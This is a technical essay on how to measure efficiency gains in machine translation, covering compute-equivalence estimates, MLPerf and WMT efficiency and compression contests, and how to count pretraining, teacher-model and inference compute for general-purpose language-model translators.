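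If the growth rate were overstated ninefold across the whole regression, the 22,000-fold gain would shrink to its ninth root, about 3. That is hard to reconcile with Gundlach and colleagues' experiments, in which a modern Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than an LSTM even at a very small scale. The bias may well be real, but it is very unlikely to be ninefold throughout. Whitfill suggests assigning methods or compute by experiment, and a simple way to do that is to retrain old and new translation systems side by side.

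Researchers also dispute what the measured progress consists of. Gundlach and colleagues argue that the date may be a proxy for compute. Training compute for notable models grew about 4.1-fold a year. Given the different slopes they measured for LSTMs and Transformers, that growth alone would raise the Transformer's advantage over an LSTM by a factor of about 1.7 every year, even with no new inventions. Someone who used the Transformer as the baseline would find no progress over the same years.

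Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, takes up this argument and calls the 8-month figure mostly an artifact of the method. Byrnes, who writes as a non-expert, separates better learning algorithms from better data, from engineering that makes fuller use of the chips, and from techniques for handling long texts. Some advances, such as training models to reason at length, can't be measured as gains in efficiency. Byrnes credits learning algorithms with less than a 10-fold gain since 2018, or about 30 per cent a year, excluding the Transformer and a corrected rule for dividing compute between model size and data.

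Byrnes tests this on nanochat, a small language model that matches OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks and costs about 600 times less to train. Byrnes guesses that the 600 is the product of a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from learning algorithms, 2.5 from engineering and 8 from better data. A count of FLOPs would reflect only the gains from algorithms and data, which multiply to 40-fold in seven years, a doubling time of 16 months. These are guesses chosen to fit a known total, but they show how much a rate can depend on what one includes. The translation figures are ambiguous in the same way, since the factor of 185 includes fuller use of the chips and the factor of 60 doesn't.

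*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025) gives the highest estimate. Scher distinguishes progress at the frontier from catch-up, which is how quickly later developers can match an existing capability with less compute. For each of several scores on an index of ten benchmarks, Scher took the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached the score with less training compute than any earlier model, and fitted a line through them. The median slope is a 16-fold reduction in compute per year. The mean, weighted by Scher's judgement of each score's reliability, is 57-fold, rounded to 60 in the title.

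The individual slopes range from 2-fold to 30,000-fold a year, and each rests on two to eight models. One commenter objected that Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, which had used an unusual amount of compute for their ability, distorted the results. When Scher removed both, the mean fell to 44-fold, the median stayed at 16-fold, and the commenter withdrew the objection. Other objections are harder to answer. Newer models may have had more training aimed at the benchmarks, and many reason at length before answering, which shifts compute from training to use. Scher's figures leave out the compute used in answering and most of the compute used in the later stages of training. Taking other research into account, Scher's overall estimate is 20-fold a year, with an 80 per cent interval of 2 to 200.

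Of these methods, Scher's is the closest to the one behind the 61-fold figure, since both take a score that an older system reached and look for the least compute that has reached it since. But many recent small models are distilled, meaning they learn from the output of larger models, and their compute totals leave out the compute used to train the larger models. The 2017 Transformer learned from human translations, not from Seq2Seq's output. A catch-up rate from 2025 therefore includes compute savings from distillation that the translation estimate could not include, so the gap between 4.5-fold and 16-fold a year is not evidence that methods improve faster now than they did then.

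## Training time, running cost and other costs to reach a fixed quality

Nobody pays for FLOPs directly. A team that trains a translation system pays for chips and electricity and waits for the result, and whoever runs the finished system pays again for every sentence. A fixed-score comparison can use any of these costs instead of compute, but each one depends on things other than the method:

hours = operations ÷ (number of chips × speed each chip achieves)

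money = number of chips × hours × price of a chip-hour

energy = number of chips × hours × average power per chip × data-centre overhead

Training time falls when a team uses more chips or faster ones, even if it changes nothing else. The cost in money depends less on the number of chips, because using twice as many for half as long costs the same, but prices differ between providers and change over time. Energy use doesn't depend on prices, but it does depend on the generation of chip and on how much extra power the building needs for cooling. A saving in operations may not bring an equal saving in time, money or energy. For example, the Evolved Transformer's saving was 1.6-fold in operations but only 1.1-fold in time on P100s.

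### Speeding up a single Transformer

Ott and colleagues trained the same model, the big Transformer, on English-German in several ways and measured how long each took to reach a perplexity of 4.32 on held-out text. At that perplexity, the model is on average as uncertain about the next word fragment as if it were choosing among 4.32 equally likely ones. They added one change to the training method at a time and averaged the times over three runs. The token counts in the table are the number of weight updates multiplied by the batch size. Because the model stays the same, the number of operations is proportional to the token count.

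| Training set-up | V100 GPUs | Minutes | Tokens (billions) | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit arithmetic | 8 | 1,429 | 4.8 | 191 |
| 16-bit arithmetic | 8 | 495 | 4.8 | 66 |
| + 16 batches per weight update | 8 | 447 | 5.5 | 60 |
| + doubled learning rate | 8 | 311 | 3.9 | 41 |
| + more tokens per GPU at once | 8 | 294 | 3.8 | 39 |
| 16 machines, doubled learning rate | 128 | 37 | 3.8 | 79 |
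| + communication during computation | 128 | 32 | 3.9 | 68 |

The largest gain on a single machine came from 16-bit arithmetic, which made training 2.9 times faster. The V100 has special circuits for it. To avoid rounding very small numbers to zero, the team scaled the loss up or down during training and kept a 32-bit copy of the weights. The model processed the same number of tokens as before, so a FLOP count would not show this gain.

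Next, they added up the gradients from 16 batches before each change to the weights, so the GPUs exchanged gradients less often. This reduced the time GPUs spent waiting for one another, which had been a problem because batches took anywhere from 0.049 to 0.228 seconds. The GPUs processed 36 per cent more tokens a second, but the model learned less from each token and needed 14 per cent more of them. Training time still fell by 10 per cent, but the extra tokens required more FLOPs, so the change would count as a loss if progress were measured in FLOPs.

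Doubling the learning rate cut both training tokens and training time by 30 per cent, and it is the only change whose full benefit would appear in a FLOP count. The last single-machine change gave each GPU more tokens at once, using memory freed by 16-bit arithmetic, and saved another 5 per cent of the time.

Spreading the work over 16 machines cut the training time from 311 minutes to 37. It fell to 32 when the machines began sending gradients for some layers while still computing others. Training was then just under 10 times faster with 16 times as many GPUs. The 32-minute run used 1.7 times as many GPU-hours as the 294-minute run, and would have cost 1.7 times as much at a fixed price per GPU-hour. At the V100's rated maximum of 300 watts, the GPUs would have used about 20 kilowatt-hours in the 32-minute run and 12 in the 294-minute run.

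From the first row to the last, training became 45 times faster, while the number of operations fell by a factor of only 1.2. Newer chips had already shortened training before any of these changes. Ott and colleagues put the original training run at about 5,000 minutes on eight P100s, compared with 1,429 minutes for their first run on eight V100s.

They also trained models on the 16 machines until the models stopped improving, rather than until they reached a fixed score. This took 85 minutes for English-German, with a score of 29.3 BLEU, and 512 minutes for English-French, with 43.2 BLEU. The English-French run took a tenth as long as the three and a half days Vaswani and colleagues needed for their big model, and it reached a higher score. However, it used about 1,090 GPU-hours instead of 672, on faster GPUs.

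Recurrent systems can also train faster with larger batches. *Large-Batch Training for LSTM and Beyond* (You, Hseu and colleagues, 2019) trained a version of GNMT with batches up to 16 times as large and still reached 21.8 BLEU on English-German. For a batch k times as large, the paper multiplied the learning rate by √k and made its initial increase last k times as long. Across four tasks with LSTM networks, this sped up training by a factor of 5.3 on average, on the same hardware and with the same number of passes through the data, so the operation count for those passes did not change.

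### MLPerf's translation tasks

MLPerf, a set of benchmarks run by a consortium of companies and universities, made time to a fixed score into a contest. It held the model nearly fixed and compared hardware and software, not methods. Mattson, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *MLPerf Training Benchmark*, describe the first two rounds. Both included two English-German translation tasks scored on newstest2014, one for GNMT and one for the Transformer:

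| Model | Target in the first round (v0.5) | Target in the second round (v0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| GNMT | 21.8 BLEU | 24.0 BLEU |
| Transformer | 25.0 BLEU | 25.0 BLEU |

In the main division, entrants had to use a model mathematically equivalent to the reference version and could adjust only a few settings, such as the batch size and learning rate. During the review period, they could also copy a competitor's settings and resubmit, so that a team could not win just by having more computing power to search for good settings. The two models had different targets, so dividing GNMT's time by the Transformer's does not give an efficiency factor.

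Timing started when the system first accessed the data and stopped when the model reached the target. The measured time excluded starting up the machines, reformatting the data and up to 20 minutes of preparing the model. For translation, each entrant submitted ten runs, and the organisers dropped the fastest and slowest and averaged the rest. They chose ten runs so that 90 per cent of the results from one system would fall within 10 per cent of each other.

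Mattson and colleagues considered lower targets, which would have made the contest cheaper to enter, but results vary much more between runs early in training. This variation weakens the 61-fold estimate, which relies on a crossing point early in a single run.

The two rounds were six months apart and used the same underlying hardware. Across the tasks common to both, the fastest 16-chip entries became 1.3 times faster on average, even though some quality targets were higher. The number of chips used in the fastest entries overall grew 5.5-fold, a figure Mattson and colleagues call an average in the text and a maximum in a chart caption. Either way, the winning times improved largely because entrants had learned to use more chips at once. New rules also helped, for example by allowing an optimizer suited to very large batches in image classification.

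Using more chips usually means using larger batches, which can increase the total computation. In MLPerf's image task, a network needed about 64 passes through the data with batches of 4,000 images but more than 80 with batches of 16,000. Mattson and colleagues put the extra computation at 30 per cent.

*Scale MLPerf-0.6 models on Google TPU-v3 Pods* (Kumar, Bittorf and colleagues, 2019) describes Google's record-setting Transformer entry in the second round. The team spread the model over 1,024 chips with two cores each, so that every core handled one training example at a time. Updating the weights then took about 45 per cent of each step, until the team divided the updates among the cores. They also cut the maximum sentence length from 256 tokens to 97, the length of the longest example in the evaluation set. That saved time on this benchmark, but a team with longer sentences to translate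 could not do the same. Training became so short that evaluation and other overheads took up most of the total time.

Comparing entries by cost would have reduced the advantage of larger systems, but Mattson and colleagues found no measure of cost or power that worked for rented machines, companies' own machines and prototypes alike. They therefore listed the number of chips beside each training time. They also devised an optional measure of scale for cloud systems, based on processors, memory and accelerators, and found that it closely tracked prices at three large providers. MLPerf dropped both translation tasks after its 2020 round.

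### The cost of running a translator

A translation service trains its model once but runs it continuously. A forward pass takes about a third of the operations of a training step, so running the model uses more total compute than training it once the model has translated about three times as many tokens as it processed in training. For the base Transformer, that is about 7.5 billion tokens, ignoring the extra computation of beam search, and a busy service would soon translate more than that.

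A series of contests on efficient translation began in 2018. *Findings of the Fourth Workshop on Neural Generation and Translation* (Heafield, Hayashi and colleagues, 2020) describes the 2020 contest, in which entrants submitted English-to-German systems trained on the same permitted data. The organisers ran every entry on identical rented machines and measured its speed, memory use and size.

The test had a million sentences. The organisers hid the ones used to score quality among filler from medical, diplomatic and other texts, because the year before they had removed a team whose system produced the test translations even when given an empty file. Another reason for the new test was that some systems had become so fast that they took longer to load than to translate the old test set.

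No entry was best at everything, so the organisers plotted quality against speed and marked the Pareto frontier, the entries that no other entry beat on both. The table shows a selection of the results. BLEU is an average over several past WMT test sets, and the costs are based on rental prices at the time, which were $0.526 an hour for the GPU machine and $4.08 an hour for the 48-core CPU machine.

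| System | Hardware | BLEU | Seconds | Cost per million sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edinburgh, large | GPU | 35.3 | 5,441 | $0.80 |
| Edinburgh, base | GPU | 34.5 | 2,385 | $0.35 |
| Edinburgh, tiny | GPU | 33.3 | 1,971 | $0.29 |
| NiuTrans, 35-6 | GPU | 32.2 | 3,166 | $0.46 |
| NiuTrans, 9-1 | GPU | 31.1 | 978 | $0.14 |
| OpenNMT, smallest | GPU | 30.0 | 706 | $0.10 |
| OpenNMT, base | 48 cores | 33.5 | 795 | $0.90 |
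| Edinburgh, tiny (corrected) | 48 cores | 32.9 | 210 | $0.24 |

Ten of the twelve GPU entries were on the frontier. NiuTrans's 35-6 was not, because Edinburgh's tiny system was both better and faster. At the top of the frontier, Edinburgh's large system scored 0.8 BLEU higher than its base system but took 2.3 times as long.

Systems can compare quite differently on speed and on cost. Edinburgh's tiny system on 48 cores was more than nine times as fast as its counterpart on the GPU, but it cost only slightly less and scored 0.4 points lower. *Neural Machine Translation Speed*, the contest's web page, concludes that GPUs were more cost-effective overall, though CPUs came close in some cases. That conclusion depends on the prices and the chips. The following year, according to the contest's 2021 page, the organisers rented a much larger GPU at $3.05 an hour and a 36-core machine at $2.70.

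Software bugs also affect running time. Edinburgh's tiny system took 14,634 seconds on a single processor core because of a memory leak. After the team fixed the leak, the same system took 4,799 seconds and scored the same. Using the first figure as a baseline would overstate a later system's speedup about threefold.

By 2021 the WMT efficiency task had 53 entries from four teams. Heafield, Zhu and Grundkiewicz (2021) report in *Findings of the WMT 2021 Shared Task on Efficient Translation* that entries could translate hundreds of millions of words for a dollar. Their slides, *WMT 2021 Efficiency Shared Task*, give a cost of about $0.001 per million characters, compared with the $10 to $20 that Microsoft, Amazon and Google charged. The $0.001 is a marginal cost that covers only the extra machine time, while a company's price must also cover development, idle machines, staff and profit. A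 measure of progress based on prices could therefore change greatly even if the technology did not.

Edinburgh helped run the contest and also competed in it, which the slides acknowledge with the line "Corruptly organizing while participating". This conflict of interest is less worrying than it would be if teams timed their own systems, because the contest used shared hardware and public test files.

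### Producing all the words at once

The systems in these contests were autoregressive, meaning they produce each word only after the words before it. Non-autoregressive systems produce every word in a single pass. They can be much faster on a GPU, which can work on many positions at once but sits partly idle when it produces one word at a time. But each word's prediction no longer depends on the other words chosen, so the words may not fit together, and quality usually suffers.

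Kasai, Pappas and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Encoder, Shallow Decoder*, argue that researchers had overestimated the speed advantage because their autoregressive baselines were poorly designed. One problem was where the baselines had their layers. An encoder processes the whole source sentence at once, but an autoregressive decoder has to run again for every output word. Counting the layers that must run one after another for a 25-word translation gives a rough idea of the effect:

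| Design | Encoder layers | Decoder layers | Layer runs in sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard autoregressive | 6 | 6 | 6 + 25 × 6 = 156 |
| Deep encoder, shallow decoder | 12 | 1 | 12 + 25 × 1 = 37 |
| Non-autoregressive | 6 | 6 | 6 + 6 = 12 |

By this count, the non-autoregressive system's advantage is 13-fold over the standard design but only about 3-fold over the rearranged one. By the earlier formula, the rearranged model's layers have 160d² weights, slightly fewer than the standard Transformer's 168d². Real layers do not all take the same time, so the 13-fold and 3-fold figures are only illustrative, but Kasai and colleagues found experimentally that a one-layer decoder with a deep enough encoder translated substantially better than strong non-autoregressive models at comparable speed.

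Results from the 2020 contest support the same conclusion. NiuTrans entered two systems, 35-6 and 35-1, apparently named for their numbers of encoder and decoder layers. The 35-1 system was 1.6 times as fast on the GPU and scored only 0.2 BLEU lower.

The other problems that Kasai and colleagues identified were incomplete speed tests and autoregressive baselines trained without distillation. Distillation trains a model on another model's translations, which tend to be simpler and more consistent than human ones, so the baselines were at a disadvantage. Speed results depend on how many sentences a GPU translates at once. A GPU translating one sentence at a time has plenty of idle capacity for a non-autoregressive model to use. When it translates many together, it is already busy, so speed depends more on the total number of operations than on how many must run in sequence.

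Helcl, Haddow and Birch (2022), in *Non-Autoregressive Machine Translation*, compared a leading non-autoregressive design with autoregressive entries from the efficiency contest. They wrote their system in C++ so that slow software would not put it at a disadvantage, and they measured actual running time. The non-autoregressive system was faster on GPUs with small batches, but almost always slower under more realistic conditions.

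Inconsistent scoring also made the earlier claims harder to judge. Schmidt, Pires and colleagues (2022), in *Non-Autoregressive Neural Machine Translation*, found that differences in tokenization shifted scores in this literature by up to 1.7 BLEU. On the GPU frontier of the 2020 contest, giving up 1.7 BLEU would increase speed by a factor of about 2.6 starting from the large Edinburgh system, or about 1.4 starting from the base system. A scoring discrepancy of that size could therefore account for a fair part of a claimed speed-up at equal quality.

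The organisers of the 2021 contest added a test in which systems translated one sentence at a time, partly to attract non-autoregressive entries, because this setting suited them best. But every entry in the test was autoregressive, with average translation times ranging from 5 to 17 milliseconds.

### Compressing general-purpose models

The efficiency contest ran again in 2022, and in 2025 WMT revived it in a different form. Instead of building small translators, teams had to shrink a large general-purpose language model while preserving its translation quality. Gaido, Gowda and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT 2025 Shared Task on Model Compression*, received 12 entries from three teams, all based on Aya Expanse 8B, a model with 8 billion parameters. They measured speed on one A100 GPU. These are some of the Czech-to-German results, with quality on a version of COMET:

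| System | COMET | Size (GB) | Tokens a second, batch of 1 | Tokens a second, batch of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 55.3 | 15.0 | 33 | 170 |
| Organisers' 4-bit version | 55.7 | 5.6 | 23 | 134 |
| LeanAya | 53.2 | 7.2 | 3 | 28 |
| Vicomtech, most layers merged | 30.6 | 7.2 | 129 | 637 |

Storing the weights in 4 bits instead of 16 cut the model to little more than a third of its size without lowering its score, but made it slower. LeanAya halved the size and kept most of the quality, but ran at less than a tenth of the original speed when translating one segment at a time. Only systems with fewer layers were much faster, and they translated far worse. At a fixed quality, these entries reduced storage but not running time.

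Teams had more success with speed in the 2026 contest. *Findings of the WMT 2026 Shared Task on Model Compression* (Gowda, Gaido and colleagues, 2026) describes entries from 13 teams, most of which compressed Gemma 3 12B, a newer model with 12 billion parameters. On one H100 GPU, the original model produced 735 characters a second, while an 8-bit version from the Microsoft team TahomaMT produced 5,591, 7.6 times as many. The 8-bit version's quality scores were within about half a point of the original's for all three language pairs, and it took up less than half the disk space.

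Most of that gain seems to have come from the software that ran the model. The organisers' own 8-bit version used a widely available library and ran at only 393 characters a second, about half the speed of the uncompressed model. TahomaMT's version of the same model, at the same nominal precision, was 14 times as fast and ran on an engine that TahomaMT had written to exploit 8-bit arithmetic.

The quality scores are provisional because the organisers did not yet have reference translations and used metrics that estimate quality from the source and the output alone. Some teams used a similar metric inside their systems. One TahomaMT entry generated four translations of each text and kept the one that a quality-estimation model preferred. For English to Egyptian Arabic, this raised its score from 62.1 to 64.3, above the original model's 61.5, but more than halved its average speed. People might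 not notice the improvement, as with GNMT's reinforcement learning. *Quantize, Qualify, Rerank* (Gowda, 2026), a paper on the TahomaMT system, warns that a single automatic metric can miss quality lost in compression and reports that metrics disagreed about the 4-bit versions. Gowda also helped organise the contest.

Teams in the open track could start from any model with fewer than 20 billion parameters. One entry used a 4-bit version of the newer Gemma 4 12B, which was 42 per cent of the size of the uncompressed Gemma 3 and scored higher on all three language pairs. Starting from a better model did more for quality than any method of compressing Gemma 3.

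Even after compression, these models need more computing power to run than dedicated translators. Edinburgh's base system of 2020 translated about 41,000 characters a second on a small GPU. TahomaMT's 8-bit system reached at most 12,700 on an H100, a far more powerful chip, when translating Czech to German in large batches. The ratio of the two speeds doesn't measure relative efficiency, because the languages and texts were different and the general-purpose model can do much more than translate news. Still, a user who needed only the quality of 2020 would save a great deal of computing by keeping the older kind of system.

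## Translation by general-purpose language models

Most new translation systems are general-purpose language models or adaptations of them. These models are trained on text of every kind and learn many tasks besides translation, so it is unclear how much of their training compute should count toward translation. Different answers can change an efficiency factor by several orders of magnitude.

### Results from WMT in 2025 and 2026

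*Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova et al., 2025) evaluates 60 systems. Teams submitted 36, all but one built on language models. The organisers added the other 24, mostly well-known language models that they simply prompted to translate. People marked the errors in each translation for 16 language pairs, which did not include English-French. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose model from Google, beat all the other systems in 14 of these pairs.

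Quality varied greatly by language. From English to Icelandic, the human translation scored 20 points higher than Gemini's on a 100-point scale. From English to Maasai, the best system averaged only 11.5 points. But the human translations were in the top group in only 6 of 15 language pairs, so the judges often preferred a machine's output.

The contest also had a "constrained" track for openly licensed models with at most 20 billion parameters. Shy-hunyuan-MT, with 7 billion parameters, led this track, reaching the top group in 10 language pairs. These results don't show that it matched Gemini, because the organisers ranked constrained systems only against each other. On automatic metrics, it ranked first among all systems in every language pair except one, but human judges rated it considerably lower than the best systems.

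The size limit applied only to the finished model. Teams could use larger models during development, for example to generate training data, so a small model in this track might still have taken a great deal of compute to produce.

The 2026 task offered up to 20 language pairs and added instructions on how to translate each text (Kocmi, 2026, *WMT26 General MT shared task*). Two developers have published automatic scores on its test set. *Hy-MT3*, Tencent's report on its own translation models, averages the scores of two language-model judges and calls the result TransRubric. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash (92.6), Qwen3.8-Max (91.3) and GPT-6.1-Sol (89.5) scored highest. All three are general-purpose models that reasoned at length before translating. Tencent's 7-billion-parameter translator, which did not, scored 81.7.

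DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash ranked first, but it was also one of the two judges, which makes that ranking doubtful. With an OpenAI model as judge, it tied with Qwen3.8-Max at 83.5, and Tencent's small model scored less than four points lower.

The other set of scores comes from *North Small Translate* (Kocmi, Bérard and colleagues, 2026), which describes a translator that Cohere built from its general-purpose model Command A+. The translator has 218 billion parameters, 25 billion of which are active for each token. On the 2026 test set, a language-model judge gave it 83.6, against 76.5 for Command A+ and 68.2 for Google Translate. On an older test set, all three scored between 80.6 and 81.0 on the learned metric xCOMET, with Cohere's translator the lowest. Cohere had used a language-model judge to select training data and to reward the model during training, so the first result probably overstates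 the improvement. The paper discloses that its lead author helps organise the WMT task.

### Three ways to count translation compute

General-purpose language models are trained for many tasks, so we can't say how much of their training compute went into translation. There are at least three ways to handle this.

One is to charge translation for the whole training run. This is the rule for Seq2Seq and the Transformer, which did nothing but translate. For a general-purpose model, it makes progress look negative. A model with 12 billion parameters, trained on 12 trillion tokens, takes:

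6 × 12 × 10^9 × 12 × 10^12 = 8.6 × 10^23 FLOPs

That is about 92,000 times the operation count for the big Transformer of 2017. The general-purpose model probably passed the Transformer's quality long before its training ended, but nobody can say when without its learning curve. It can also answer questions, write software and translate between dozens of languages, but this rule does not count those abilities.

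Another option is to count only the training that a developer added for translation. This suits a team that adapts a free model, because someone else has already done the pretraining, the long first stage of training on general text. But it omits nearly all the compute that made the translations possible. If a user prompts a general-purpose model to translate, the added training is zero, so the efficiency factor over any older system is infinite.

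The third option is to count a share of the pretraining compute toward translation. One could use the share of the training text that consists of translations, but a model also learns to write good French from ordinary French text. One could instead use the share of the finished model's use that is translation, but then the compute counted would change whenever users' habits did. No share is obviously right, and the choice can determine which of two models looks more efficient.

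### TranslateGemma 12B and Gemma 3 27B

TranslateGemma shows how much the counting rule matters. *TranslateGemma Technical Report* (2026), by the Google Translate Research Team, describes adapting three sizes of Gemma 3, an open general-purpose model, to translation. The team reports that the adapted 12-billion-parameter model surpassed the original 27-billion-parameter model.

The adaptation had two stages. In the first, supervised fine-tuning, the model learned from examples of good translations. In the second, reinforcement learning, it produced its own translations and received rewards from several automatic judges. The model card, Google's *translategemma-27b-it*, gives 4.3 billion tokens for the first stage and 10.2 million for the second. For the 12B model, the first stage therefore took:

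6 × 12 × 10^9 × 4.3 × 10^9 = 3.1 × 10^20 FLOPs

By the same formula, the second stage took less than 10^18 FLOPs. Generating and judging the translations would add to that, but probably not enough to matter here.

The calculations below are based on an assumed 12 trillion pretraining tokens for the 12B model and 14 trillion for the 27B model. At those token counts, pretraining took 8.6 × 10^23 FLOPs for the smaller model and 2.3 × 10^24 for the larger one. Translation training added only 0.04 per cent to the smaller model's compute.

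| Compute charged to translation | Gemma 3 27B (FLOPs) | TranslateGemma 12B (FLOPs) | Efficiency factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| All training | 2.3 × 10^24 | 8.6 × 10^23 | 2.6 |
| 1% of pretraining, plus added training | 2.3 × 10^22 | 9.0 × 10^21 | 2.5 |
| 0.1% of pretraining, plus added training | 2.3 × 10^21 | 1.2 × 10^21 | 1.9 |
| 0.01% of pretraining, plus added training | 2.3 × 10^20 | 4.0 × 10^20 | 0.6 |
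| All training for the 27B model, only added training for the 12B | 2.3 × 10^24 | 3.1 × 10^20 | 7,300 |

The factor of 2.6 comes almost entirely from the smaller model's size and shorter pretraining. It falls as less of the pretraining is counted towards translation, and when that share is below about 0.02 per cent, the adapted model looks less efficient than the original. The factor of 7,300 comes from applying a different rule to each model, an easy mistake to make when one paper reports a pretraining run and another reports only fine-tuning. Even the added training was not all for translation, since 30 per cent of the fine-tuning mixture was general instructions, included to preserve the model's other abilities.

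If the assumed number of pretraining tokens for one model were off by a factor of two, the figure of 2.6 would change by the same factor, but the gap between the first and last rows of the table would not narrow meaningfully.

The added training is also large by the standards of older translators, taking 33 times as much compute as the big Transformer by operation count. But Google generated translations for about 85 language pairs, and dividing the translation part of the fine-tuning equally among them gives each about 2.6 × 10^18 FLOPs, which is between the full training runs of the base and big Transformers. This division is artificial because what a model learns from one language pair can help with others.

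### Whether the smaller model reached the same quality

The factors in the table are based on the assumption that TranslateGemma 12B matched Gemma 3 27B. On a test covering 55 language pairs, TranslateGemma 12B scored better on two automatic metrics. It scored 3.60 on MetricX, where lower is better, against 4.04 for Gemma 3 27B, and 83.5 on COMET against 83.1. But a version of MetricX supplied some of the rewards used to train TranslateGemma. COMET was not used for rewards, though the difference of 0.4 points on it is small.

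Human judgements support the opposite conclusion. The scores below are weighted counts of the errors that professional translators marked in translations across ten language pairs, so lower is better.

| Language pair | TranslateGemma 12B | Gemma 3 27B | TranslateGemma 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English–Italian | 2.0 | 2.5 | 1.8 |
| English–German | 3.2 | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| English–Marathi | 4.6 | 4.7 | 3.1 |
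| English–Korean | 4.6 | 3.8 | 3.1 |
| English–Swahili | 5.2 | 5.2 | 4.2 |
| Czech–Ukrainian | 8.5 | 6.3 | 5.3 |
| English–Chinese | 8.4 | 7.4 | 6.3 |
| English–Serbian | 15.8 | 10.4 | 8.7 |
| Czech–German | 11.4 | 10.2 | 10.3 |
| Japanese–English | 15.7 | 11.6 | 13.4 |
| Average | 7.9 | 6.4 | 5.9 |

Human judges rated the smaller model better than Gemma 3 27B in two language pairs, equal in one and worse in seven. *TranslateGemma Technical Report* calls it "competitive" with the larger model, especially for widely used languages. But on average it did not reach the threshold, so the human ratings give no efficiency factor for the ten pairs together, however compute is counted.

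Comparing the two 27B models avoids most of these difficulties. They share the same pretraining, and the adapted model used only about 0.03 per cent more compute. Its average error score was 9 per cent lower, and it did better in seven of the ten language pairs. It did worse from Japanese to English, mainly because it mistranslated names. Because the two models used nearly the same compute, the result suggests that a little well-chosen translation training improves translation far more than the same amount of extra pretraining would. The comparison does not show how much extra pretraining would have given the same improvement.

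### Compute spent on a teacher

Gemini 2.5 Flash generated most of TranslateGemma's training examples. Google's announcement, *TranslateGemma*, describes this distillation as passing on the "intuition" of the Gemini models. The count of 3.1 × 10^20 FLOPs leaves out the compute used to train Gemini 2.5 Flash and to generate the examples.

The second omission may be larger than the count. For each language pair, the team took a million source texts and had Gemini translate each one twice. The team used the difference in quality between the two translations to pick up to 10,000 texts that seemed likely to benefit from more attempts. Gemini then translated each of those 128 times, and the team used an automatic metric to select the best results. Choosing the texts took 2 million translations per language pair, and the repeated attempts added up to 1.28 million more. For 85 language pairs, the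 total is up to about 280 million.

Google doesn't disclose the size of Gemini 2.5 Flash, but generating a token takes about two FLOPs per active parameter. Assuming the translations averaged 100 tokens, generating them took more compute than fine-tuning the 12B model if Gemini had more than about 5.5 billion active parameters. Three model sizes were fine-tuned on these examples, so each might reasonably be assigned only part of that compute.

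Gemma 3 27B, the larger model in the comparison, also helped train the 12B model. Google trained a version of it to find translation errors and used that version as one of the automatic judges during reinforcement learning. Google therefore could not have made the supposedly more efficient 12B model this way without also training the larger one.

Whether to count the compute used to train a teacher model depends on the purpose of the estimate. If Google would have trained Gemini anyway, the only Gemini compute to add to TranslateGemma's total is the compute used for sampling. An estimate of all the compute needed to produce a 12B translator of this quality should also include at least part of Gemini's training.

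Other developers of translation models also use teacher models. At Cohere, one model marked the errors in a draft by the model in training, and another corrected them, for up to ten rounds. The corrected translation then served as the preferred answer and the original draft as the rejected one. The 2026 conference programme, in Machine Translate's *WMT26*, includes a Yandex paper on adapting a 235-billion-parameter model and distilling it into one with 8 billion. Comparing only the final training runs of such systems can make it look as if compute was saved when it was shifted to another model.

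### Using more compute for each translation

A team can also improve quality by spending more compute when the model translates. Many language models have a thinking mode, in which they generate a long passage of working before the final translation. Tencent estimates the running compute as:

compute per text ≈ 2 × active parameters × generated tokens

The generated tokens include any working the model writes out. The formula leaves out the compute needed to read the source text, and this omission matters more when the output is short. If a text and its translation have 100 tokens each, adding 900 tokens of working multiplies the estimate by 10 but multiplies the total compute, including reading, by only 5.5.

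*Hy-MT3* gives scores on the 2026 WMT test with and without thinking:

| Model | TransRubric, without thinking | TransRubric, with thinking | Gain | Gain by OpenAI's judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma4-E2B | 58.1 | 60.7 | 2.6 | 3.1 |
| Gemma4-E4B | 65.4 | 66.2 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| Gemma4-26B-A4B | 76.9 | 82.1 | 5.2 | 4.2 |
| Gemma4-31B | 80.0 | 84.1 | 4.1 | 2.5 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 72.7 | 78.8 | 6.1 | 0.9 |
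| Kimi-K3.1-Pro | 85.9 | 89.5 | 3.6 | 1.4 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 86.9 | 91.3 | 4.5 | 2.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 83.7 | 92.6 | 8.9 | 4.3 |

Thinking helped the two smallest models least, as measured by TransRubric. The other judge's scores show no such pattern, and they show a much smaller gain for most of the larger models. Qwen3.8-27B gained 6.1 points on TransRubric but 0.9 with the other judge. TransRubric's second judge was an earlier Qwen model, and both judges may favour the kind of translation that models like themselves produce.

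These scores allow a rough comparison of a small model that thinks with a larger one that doesn't. Gemma4-26B-A4B with thinking scored about two points higher than Gemma4-31B without it, by both measures. The smaller model has about 4 billion active parameters, as its name indicates, while the larger one uses all 31 billion for every token. The smaller model therefore takes less compute to run as long as it generates no more than about 7.8 times as many tokens (31 ÷ 4). Tencent says that thinking usually takes from several times to more than ten times as much compute, so at equal compute the smaller model might score higher or lower than the larger one. Determining which would require the number of tokens each model generated.

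Thinking did not make up for a large difference in ability. Gemma4-E4B with thinking was still more than ten points below Gemma4-26B-A4B without it.

Training for translation also seems to reduce the inference compute needed to reach a given score. Tencent's Hy-MT3-30B-A3B and the general-purpose Qwen3.6-35B-A3B both have about 3 billion active parameters. On the WMT test, Tencent's model scored 85.6 without thinking, while Qwen scored 73.2 without thinking and 76.3 with it. Tencent's model also scored more than six points higher than Qwen, with or without thinking, when graded by OpenAI's judge. The two models have different origins, so translation training may not explain the whole gap.

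Hy-MT3-30B-A3B averaged 88.5 over four sets of tests, while Qwen3.8-Max without thinking averaged 88.0 and used more than 30 times as much running compute. That is an efficiency factor of at least 30 for running compute, but the factor depends on the threshold score. On difficult Chinese-English texts that require specialist knowledge, Qwen3.8-Max scored 92.3 and the smaller model scored 88.9, so no factor can be calculated at the higher score. Tencent suggests that larger models have more room to store knowledge of the world.

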